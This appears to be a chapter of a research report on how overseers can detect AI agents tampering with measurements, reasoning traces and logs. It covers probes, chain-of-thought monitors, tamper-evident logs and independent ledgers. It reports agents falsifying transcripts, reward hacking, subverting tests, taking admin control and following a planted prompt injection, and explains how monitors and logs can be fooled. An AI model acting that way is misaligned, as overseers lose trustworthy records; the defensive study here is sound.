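A bank can enforce a refund limit because it can count its own money. For many tasks the overseer has no such outside measurement, for example when an agent's plan is too complicated for anyone else to follow. Researchers have therefore tried to detect tampering from the AI system itself, by looking for signs of it in the system's internal calculations or in the reasoning it writes down before it acts.

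### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem through a thought experiment. An AI operates a building full of equipment that protects a diamond from thieves. Its main component, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage they would rate highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the footage. But the camera will show a diamond on its pedestal if the AI stops the thief, and also if someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

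Christiano and colleagues think it makes sense to install many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. A capable enough system might defeat all the sensors, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers a predictor, a model that forecasts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, the predictor can forecast that picture reliably only if its calculations take the tampering into account. The paper calls such information latent knowledge because it affects the prediction without appearing in it. To elicit it, the paper proposes training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal calculations.

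People can check the reporter's answers only in simple cases, and two very different reporters would pass those checks. A "direct translator" finds the diamond's position in the predictor's calculations and reports whether it is in the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so training on those cases could produce either one. They differ when tampering fools people, which is when the overseer needs the answer. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies their mistakes.

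The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the thought experiment, later looked for a way around this. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that honest readings agree because they reflect the same world, whereas faked readings agree because someone designed them to. A bad-data detector can't tell these cases apart because it checks only whether the readings agree. But the predictor may use different internal processes to forecast the two cases, and a tool that recognized the unusual process could catch false readings that match perfectly.

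### Four collections of faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of such tools. In measurement tampering, an AI system makes measurements indicate a good outcome that did not occur. The Redwood Research team built four datasets of text examples, and each example has several measurements and a true answer.

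| Collection | What the model reads | Measurements | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | Printouts of the vault's shine, hardness and contents | Is the diamond still there? |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI's plan to meet a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | Is the money in the account? |
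| Text properties | A text, with rules for revising it if certain conditions hold | Whether the revised text has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Does the last condition hold? |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, some tests and a function | Whether each test passes | Is the function correct? |

In one diamond example, the protector's code makes the vault always report a diamond's shine and list a diamond among its contents, and someone has added a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber takes the diamond, but all three printouts still look right. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. The task is to distinguish it from a real positive, in which the measurements look just as good and the diamond is there.

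Every collection includes trusted examples, which are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth, and untrusted examples, where some successes are fake. The diamond collection has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are fake positives. The researchers did not give the detection methods the true answers for the untrusted examples. They used those answers to score the methods and to train comparison models, whose scores are roughly the best to expect.

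The predictor is a language model, which is first trained to predict the measurements. Most of the methods then add a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates as it processes text. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses a standard formula to convert the total to a probability. Real models have thousands of activations, but in an example with only two, activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −1 give a total of 1.5, which converts to a probability of 82%.

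The score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on trusted examples | Retrains the whole model where the answers are known | Simple baseline |
| Train on all examples | Predicts whether every measurement looks good, in the hope of less confidence about fakes | Simple baseline |
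| Probe on trusted examples | Leaves the measurement predictor unchanged and trains only a probe | Below 0.5 on stories |
| Evidence of tampering | Trains a probe to separate trusted examples from those whose measurements disagree | 0.93 to 0.95 on diamonds, 0.86 on stories, above the baselines on text properties |
| Dirtiness | Trains a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, since fakes may look stranger | 0.91 on diamonds, lower than the evidence probe on stories, above the baselines on text properties |
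| Concept erasure | Removes the signal for "all measurements look good" from the activations, then trains a probe on trusted examples | Above the baselines on diamonds, lower than the evidence probe on stories |
| Exclusion | Skips untrusted successes when training the overall prediction | 0.89 on diamonds, poor on stories |

No method clearly beat the baselines on function correctness. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the diamonds results, saying in one place that four methods come close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that none does.

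The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, learns from failed tampering. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage disagrees, so researchers can label the example as tampering without knowing what really happened. They hope that successful tampering produces similar activations. The diamond and story collections contain many such failures, but the other two don't, because their measurements often disagree for reasons other than tampering, such as an incorrect function.

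In one version of the stories, the researchers added a passage stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the probe stopped working. They suspect that it had learned to detect whether the overseer would notice tampering, instead of whether tampering occurred. This would be much the same failure as the human simulator's. Training a whole new model on the same labels worked better, with some versions scoring between 0.9 and 0.95.

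Function correctness is the collection closest to a problem developers already face, and it resembles the payment program. A function can pass every test and still be wrong, and these methods gave an overseer almost no help in detecting such functions. This may reflect the model's limits more than the methods', because the model was also poor at predicting which tests would pass. The researchers also wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, so no AI system in the study tampered with anything to earn a reward.

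### Results since 2023

Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the test in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and found that the evidence probe was still the best method on two of the collections. It scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from 2023. They suspect that random differences in training explain the higher scores, and they advise against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

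Even an AUROC of 0.985 leaves many false alarms. If the scores of real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level that catches 95% of the fakes will also flag about 8% of the real successes. If one success in a hundred is fake, only about one in nine flagged successes will be fake. A detector that catches the same share of fakes would flag about 25% of the real successes at an AUROC of 0.95, and about 55% at 0.86.

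Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, addresses the choice between the two reporters more directly. It trains two classifiers to give the same answers on trusted examples but disagree confidently on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns to detect good-looking measurements and the other learns to detect good outcomes. ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the diamonds. On the stories it was further behind, but still well above the baselines. It needs no measurements from the untrusted examples, so it might work against an agent whose tampering never visibly fails. But the user must estimate in advance how often the two answers differ, and a poor estimate makes ACE less accurate.

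Other researchers look for any departure from a model's normal internal workings, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers at EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately when a question began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". They recorded the models' typical internal activity on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the activity on each harder question differed from it. This measure distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

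A detector could get a perfect score on that test by picking up on the name alone. EleutherAI therefore repeated it with many names, using new ones for the test. The best average score fell to 0.87 when the detector had only normal examples to learn from, and was 0.94 when it could also use the whole unlabelled batch it was judging. The detectors were almost perfect on some sets of questions and unreliable on others.

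*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports more consistent results, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for detecting several kinds of backdoor in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can later trigger. The method measures how well a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's behaviour on a new input. The result is encouraging, but a planted backdoor may be easier to separate from normal behaviour than tampering that a model learned on its own, along with its other abilities.

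### Probes on a working model

Developers can also run a probe continuously while a model works. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that reads the model's activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and produces a score for harm. The alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads all of the first model's input and output. A text monitor can be precise, but it costs more and slows the system down.

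Probes began as a research tool for finding out what information a network contains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that recent probes reliably detect high-stakes conversations and hidden deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text. Probes are not yet widely used. Legitimate security work can look much like an attack, and checking every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

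A high score can also mislead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a probe can score 0.998 without identifying malicious content. For instance, if all the malicious examples in a test mentioned passwords, a probe could score well by detecting passwords. The paper also notes that a monitor with a score of 0.94 can make an agent less successful once the monitor's warnings trigger interventions.

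A probe has a clear advantage over a transcript because the agent doesn't write the probe's output. When an agent inserts "tests passed" into a log, a probe measures the calculations that produced the words. But those calculations come from the same network whose behaviour is in doubt, so a probe isn't an independent sensor. Training changes the network's activations along with its behaviour, so an ordinary update can make a probe out of date. If developers reward a model for low probe scores, it may learn to produce them while behaving as before.

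### The written chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text is easier to check than activations because a person can read it, but in practice a second language model usually reads it and flags anything suspicious.

In 2025, OpenAI tested such a monitor on an agent that had to make a set of programming tests pass. The monitor received the agent's chain of thought, actions and final outputs. It was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, and much better than a monitor that received only the actions and outputs. During training, the agent found two ways to get the reward without doing the work, and both affected nearly all its training tasks.

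Wijk and colleagues relied on the same kind of evidence to conclude that the July 2026 agents had falsified their transcripts to fool a scorer. That conclusion is reliable only to the extent that what an agent writes matches what determines its actions.

How closely a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour depends on training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a programming task despite being told not to. One run used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. The model from that run wrote reasoning that did not match what it did, while the other model's reasoning did match. An overseer could therefore see very different reasoning behind the same misbehaviour, though two runs are too few to establish how common this is.

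The most direct risk comes from scoring the reasoning. Suppose a grader gives an agent 0 points if its reasoning admits to cheating, 1 point if it cheats without saying so, and 0.7 points on average for honest work. Training will then favour silent cheating. Developers who want to monitor the chain of thought therefore try not to show it to graders. Both probes and chain-of-thought monitors can also fail when someone deliberately works against them.

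### When graders read the reasoning by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly shown the chain of thought to some of its graders, which are language models whose scores feed into the reward. OpenAI found the error with a new automated system that searched its past training runs. For its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring, and shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research.

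The resulting critique, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees. OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' results on a test of how well a monitor can read them stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same test result, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

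Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence because it rules out a large and obvious effect, though not a small effect on something rare but important. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (the review's own figure is ten times too high). A comparison of average scores or a general test of the reasoning would miss this, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish because training involves so many attempts.

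The hardest question for outsiders to answer is how much training that would take, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately rewarded or penalized certain features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. These experiments did not substantially change the features, even though all but one affected more attempts than the accident did in any released model. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for the features OpenAI tested, but points out that a rare admission of bad aims might disappear faster than a confident tone.

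The reviewer roughly estimates a 3% chance that the accident taught the models to hide such things. Even if it did, their reasoning would probably still reveal a damaging action they were about to take. But overseers would lose early evidence that a model has bad aims, and later models that learn from its outputs could hide the same things.

Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error, near the end of Opus 4.6's training, had affected less than 0.01% of its samples. The post also praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

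The larger error should have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. The smaller error would turn up in such a sample less than 1% of the time. As a more sensitive check, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and seeing whether the reward changes. Like a planted test failure, this doesn't rely on anyone's account of what the graders can see.

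Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. Training on a model's visible answers can also change its hidden reasoning, and new models often learn from the outputs of old ones. Redwood Research suspects that either effect could matter more than OpenAI's accident. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do. He guesses that this is largely because of training, but that the accidents are not the main cause. He and his co-author think such training mostly affects reasoning that a model could do without writing it down. A long, difficult plan may therefore still appear in the written reasoning even when a short lie no longer does.

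Usually only the developer can check whether training has affected a reading in these ways. Redwood Research's favourable verdict relies partly on trusting OpenAI. The company added important details after the reviewer asked for them, but it left some claims without public evidence. The reviewer calls OpenAI's analysis "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that the company would publish only what helps its case.

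## Records the agent does not write

An overseer who cannot verify what happens inside a model can still check what it did if there is an accurate record. One way to get such a record is to protect the log that the agent's software writes, so that later changes can be detected. Another is to have someone else write a second record. Only the second record can reveal an event that the agent's software left out.

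### How a log can reveal changes

A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short number. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same number.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the payment program's log has 100 entries, and the tenth records the failed refund test. If someone changes "1 failed" to "0 failed", the tenth entry no longer matches the hash stored in the eleventh. But anyone who can edit the file can also recalculate the hash in the eleventh entry, then the twelfth, and so on to the end, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

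Digital signatures make it harder to alter a log undetected. The logging software signs each entry with a secret key, and an intruder without the key can't sign altered entries. But the software needs access to the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine usually gets it too.

In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a remedy based on repeatedly replacing the key. In a simple version, the software marks each entry with a code that takes a secret key to make or check. It then calculates the next key from the current one, using a function that is impractical to reverse, and erases the current one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 60 finds key 61 and can forge every later entry, but can't work out key 10 to forge entry 10. An auditor who kept a copy of the first key can calculate all the others and check the whole log.

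Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that provides it, requires little computation, and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

The intruder could still delete entries 41 to 60 and leave a log that seems to have stopped at 40. To make this detectable, the software regularly sends another party a checkpoint containing the latest hash and the number of entries so far. That hash depends on every earlier entry, so if anything before the checkpoint is changed or deleted, the log will no longer match it.

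### A logger that was never honest

Forward integrity assumes that the logging software could be trusted until somebody broke in. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops that assumption. Its design suits AI agents better, because an agent that can influence its own log may have done so from the first entry.

In this design, each program that reports an event gets back a commitment, a signed number that depends on every entry so far, and immediately passes it to outside auditors. An auditor can then demand proof that a particular event is still in the log, or that today's log begins with last week's log, unchanged. A logger that shows different versions of the log to different auditors cannot prove that one version continues the other, so the auditors will catch it if they compare commitments.

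With a plain hash chain, the auditor has to go through every entry between two commitments. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a tree of eight, the logger supplies only three other hashes, one for each level. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed a 3 KB proof, where a chain might have needed 800 MB.

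Crosby and Wallach write that tampering with a log can be detected only if someone examines it, and they assume at least one incorruptible auditor. They also accept that a malicious program could submit garbage, which the log would preserve like any other entry.

### A flight recorder for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these techniques to AI agents. Its recorder stores the action the model proposed, the rules that allowed it, any human approval, the command that ran, and what changed as a result. It links the entries in a chain, builds a tree over each batch of 100, and publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain. The blockchain replaces the other party that holds the checkpoints, which is useful when two organizations in a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

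Researchers altered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events and created rival versions of the log that split from the original at ten different points.

| Change | Caught by the chain | Caught by chain and tree | Caught with published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
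| Substituting a rival version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only changes to the final entry, which can't be checked against a later one. Neither speed nor cost is an obstacle, because recording an event typically took about 48 microseconds and the checkpoints cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. If one event happens per second, an intruder can still rewrite up to 100 seconds of history that no checkpoint covers yet. Adding a checkpoint every ten events would reduce that to ten seconds and raise the price to about $23 per 100,000 events.

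These results concern entries that reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that they do not aim for a complete record, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. They also warn that entries written after an intruder has taken over the whole machine are untrustworthy.

### Two histories that leave the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Yue Zhao and colleagues, proves that better cryptography cannot close this gap. The proof is short, but it depends on precise assumptions about what each party can do.

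The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records left from it.

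An auditor applies a rule to the records to test the claim that every action complied with a policy. The rule can return "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when the claim is true.

R(w) denotes the records the rule reads in world w. The paper's lemma is that if the claim is true in world w₁ but false in world w₂, and R(w₁) = R(w₂), a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Because the records are the same, the rule must return the same answer in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.

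Suppose an agent sends two approved emails, a and b, and logs both. In a second case, it also sends c, which nobody approved, and leaves c out of the log. The two logs are identical, so no sound rule based only on the log can confirm that every email was approved. The undetectable attacks on power grids that Pasqualetti and colleagues describe have the same structure, since two different situations produce the same readings.

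Two corollaries extend the result:

- **Coverage:** If a violating action could always have happened without changing the independent records, a sound rule can never return "supported". Whatever the records show, there is another world with the same records and one more violation.
- **Integrity and completeness:** In that situation, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries don't help. An omitted action changes none of those entries, so every check still passes.

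A third corollary is that if the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, such as the recipient of an email, the independent records must show that approval. The agent's own note that somebody clicked "yes" isn't enough.

One authenticated record of a violation is enough to refute a claim that the agent complied, however many other records are missing, but supporting the claim requires records that would have shown any violation. Even an independent record is not enough if the agent can bypass it, for example by sending mail through a second server.

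The lemma applies only to rules that are never wrong. An overseer who accepts a small chance of error could plant test events and count how many reach the log, as described earlier for failed tests. But this method also relies on a record the agent doesn't write, the list of planted events.

The assumption that agents never invent entries is too generous, given the falsified transcripts of July 2026. The lemma and corollaries hold without it, because the worlds used in their proofs are still possible. But refutation becomes weaker, because an auditor could no longer take the agent's own entry as proof that an action happened.

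### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

The paper applies its method to an invented firm, resembling a law firm, where an agent reads a folder of documents and emails them out. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the paper narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment before it was sent.

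The agent writes one record. An authorization server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries, including a hash of each attachment.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names an approval | Shows that approval, for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered, attachment matches | Complied |
| Second | A confirmation in the chat window | Complete log, no approval | Delivered | Violated |
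| Third | Names no approval | Log for that hour lost | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth | No entry | No approval | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The agent's log lists only three emails, but it is signed and chained, and it passes verification. An auditor without the gateway's record would have no reason to look for a fourth.

The gateway's record proves that somebody sent the fourth email, but not that the agent did. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the logging software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the auditor might be able to tell which of these happened. The firm's claim is false either way, because the second email contradicts it.

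### Twenty-eight false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same distinction on working software. They focused on the harness because it usually writes the record of a run. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no protected log, and the other three had only one that they wrote themselves. A language model did the audit, and a second model from another vendor agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts.

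In their smallest and easiest test, the researchers modified a coding assistant called aider to falsify its own record while keeping a hash chain over it. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and "every test passes".

The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as the theory predicts, because the records were already false when aider calculated the hashes. A second record, kept outside the harness, revealed all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications. The same checks raised no alarms on 28 ordinary aider runs.

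The outside record, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, covers the harness's messages with the model and its actions on the computer, neither of which the harness can avoid. A program between the harness and the model copies every message, and other software logs each program that starts and each file that changes. The researchers then reconcile the ledger with the harness's own record by checking each against the other. An entry found only in the ledger is an omission, while one found only in the harness's record has been fabricated or changed.

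The ledger also revealed an unintended omission. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 records looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made, for this or a similar reason.

### Careful readers and a second record

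Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could detect alterations without the ledger. They made a copy of each record with one entry removed, changed or added, and asked language models and people whether anyone had altered it. They tested the ledger on different records, so the rows in the table are not directly comparable.

| Reader or check | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
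|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Ledger, five record formats | 95% | 1% |
| Ledger, with all rules fixed in advance | 97% | 0% |

The 1% makes the ledger look better than it is, because the researchers added several exemptions after seeing these records. The exemptions cover text that appears in a record but not in the ledger for innocent reasons, such as the last test result of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. Without them, the ledger would have flagged 32%. The last row is more convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs. Its 0% refers only to the search for fabrications. The search for omissions did flag unaltered records, but those flags were for real omissions by SWE-agent.

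The models used the records to correctly identify the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the 14 runs with the invented paragraph, it quoted that paragraph every time as the agent's own report. It flagged all 14 when they asked directly whether the record was faithful. Neither of the two models they asked could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Newer models may read more carefully, but the lemma applies to any reader when an omission leaves no trace.

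The researchers then gave a language model the checking rules and asked it to insert fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record passed, because the original check tested only whether a sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A one-line change limited each ledger entry to matching one entry in the record, and the revised check caught all 50 attempts in the next round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format, where the original check had flagged none.

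A harness that gives the model false output is harder to detect, because the false output enters the ledger too. In 14 runs, the researchers set up the harness to change a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger. The copied messages then matched the false ledger entry. But the ledger also contained the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result.

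A matching ledger shows that a record is accurate, but the model's statements in that record may still be false. If the model itself had falsely claimed to have rerun the tests, the ledger and the record would both contain the claim, and the overseer would have to check the list of programs that ran to see that no test had started. The ledger also can't confirm the instructions a harness attributes to the user, and it has only the exit code for a run's final tool output.

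The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, and the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much. They tested it on only five harnesses and on tasks of up to seven minutes, and they assumed that whoever runs the ledger is honest. They could check that assumption in one set of runs, because the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 exchanges, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

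### Recording at the edge of the operating system

Dai and colleagues set up the computers their agents worked on. A company can watch an agent on an ordinary machine by recording its activity in the kernel, the core part of the operating system that every program has to use to open a file, start another program or connect to the network.

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built, records an agent's activity without requiring changes to the agent's code. It attaches small probes to the kernel and to the software library that encrypts network traffic. The kernel probes record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. The library probes copy the agent's messages to and from the language model before encryption or after decryption. These messages may include confidential prompts, so the recordings need protection too.

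These recordings show what happened on the computer but not why. In them, an agent writing a script to analyse data looks the same as one writing malware. AgentSight therefore links each action to a message from the model. It checks whether the agent's program started the one that acted, directly or through other programs, whether the action came within half a second of the message, and whether both involve the same file, address or command. A second language model then judges whether the actions fit the task.

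In one trial, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent sent an outside server a system file listing the machine's user accounts. AgentSight's second model flagged this as an attack because sending the file had nothing to do with building the project. This single success on a planted attack doesn't show how often the model would misjudge ordinary work.

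An agent can also arrange for something to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. The script gives an attacker remote control of the computer. AgentSight can't link the attack to the agent, because the scheduler that runs the script isn't part of the agent's program and an hour far exceeds AgentSight's time limit.

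The AgentLoupe system attaches a label to each request that the agent sends to the model. The label passes to any program the agent starts and any file it writes, then to any program that opens or runs that file. When a scheduler ran a script the agent had written, the label led back to the original request. Tracing also worked when one session left a malicious instruction in a file and a later session followed it.

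Bao and colleagues measured how much each system slowed down Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Task | Time without recording | Added by AgentSight | Added by AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code project | 167 seconds | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 100 seconds | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 23 seconds | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues found an average slowdown of 2.9% for AgentSight, on a different machine. Either slowdown seems acceptable for work that matters. The accuracy of the labels is a bigger uncertainty. If labels spread too freely, almost everything on the computer will be linked to the agent, and if they spread too little, the overseer will miss real connections. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often either happens.

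### If the agent controls the recorder

Kernel recording is independent only while the agent lacks administrator rights. With those rights, the agent could remove the probes, stop the program that collects their output, edit the stored results, or search the computer's memory for the current logging key. Records already stored elsewhere would stay intact, as in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, but the overseer could no longer trust new ones from that machine.

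Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues report a test in which an agent used such rights against the recorder. This could happen, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of a server in July 2026.

It helps to keep the recorder outside the machine the agent works on. In the runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues confined each harness so that it could reach the network only through the program that copied its messages, and it had no permission to write to the outside part of the ledger. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs, but these were ordinary coding tasks, not serious attempts to escape. A record held by another organization, such as the model provider's copies, is further out of the agent's reach, but it covers only what passes through that organization.

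### What the law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. An agent's use, or the product it is part of, determines whether it counts as high-risk, so many agents will fall outside the rule.

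Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it also doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. A harness that keeps only its own log could apparently meet the basic recording requirement.

Technical standards may fill in some of the details:

| Document | Status in September 2026 | Does it name an independent writer? |
|---|---|---|
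| ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging | Final draft | Not established |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers logging | Awaiting approval | Not established |
| AIMS, an internet standards draft on agents' identities and permissions | Early working draft | No |

The first two remain open because Zhao and colleagues could not access the texts. AIMS, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but as a working draft it creates no legal duty. Its minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to send an email, without naming the recipient.

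*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes that future guidance require a named second writer for every class of consequential action, along with routine reconciliation of the two records. The second record would hold only the details needed for the check, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept.

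## Designing oversight that reveals its own corruption

An overseer can rarely make every record trustworthy, but can arrange the records so that false ones are detected. The records from one writer form a channel. More precisely, then, if at most q channels are corrupt, the overseer should either reach the correct verdict or get an alarm.

In symbols, let x be the state, v(x) the correct verdict on it, and r the records that arrive. For every state, and for every way of changing, removing or inventing records on up to q channels, the overseer's rule R must give

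R(r) = v(x) or R(r) = alarm

A rule that always raises the alarm would satisfy this, so the design also needs a limit on false alarms when all the channels are sound. It rests on four assumptions:

1. At most q channels are corrupt. Channels that a single password, person or fault could corrupt together count as one.
2. Any two situations that call for different verdicts leave different genuine records on more than q channels. Corrupting q of them then leaves at least one contradiction, as with power meters. An action that only the agent's own log could show breaks this assumption.
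3. The overseer knows when each record is due and notices if it doesn't arrive.
4. Whoever compares the records does so correctly, and the agent can neither influence the comparison nor block the alarm.

The overseer also needs a more definite claim to check than "our agent is safe." *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls for four things to be specified before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who or what wrote them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

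### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the shop's accountant oversees the agent. The claim is that every payment in a given week went to an approved supplier, for goods that arrived, at the agreed price, and that the agent reported all the payments.

| Channel | Writer | How the agent could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly report | The agent | Write anything |
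| Agent's log | The agent's software | Insert, omit or change entries |
| Bank ledger | The bank | Make payments |
| Receipts and statements | Each supplier | Make payments, or mislead the supplier |
| Stock count | Warehouse staff | Order goods, or mislead the staff |

The report and the log count as one channel because the agent could falsify both, so the accountant has to download the bank ledger with a login the agent can't use. If the agent attaches a copy of the bank statement to its report, it could falsify that copy too.

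Double-entry bookkeeping provides the consistency test. Each transaction appears as two equal entries, so a $5,000 payment for lamps reduces the shop's cash by $5,000 and its debt to the lamp supplier by the same amount. For each supplier,

opening debt + goods received × agreed price − payments = closing debt

If a single agent writes all the account books, they can balance and still be false. The agent can write both entries for a payment it never made, and they will balance, just as the false meter readings of 13, 5 and 18 were consistent with each other. The accountant therefore gets the payments from the bank, the closing debts from the suppliers and the quantities from the warehouse.

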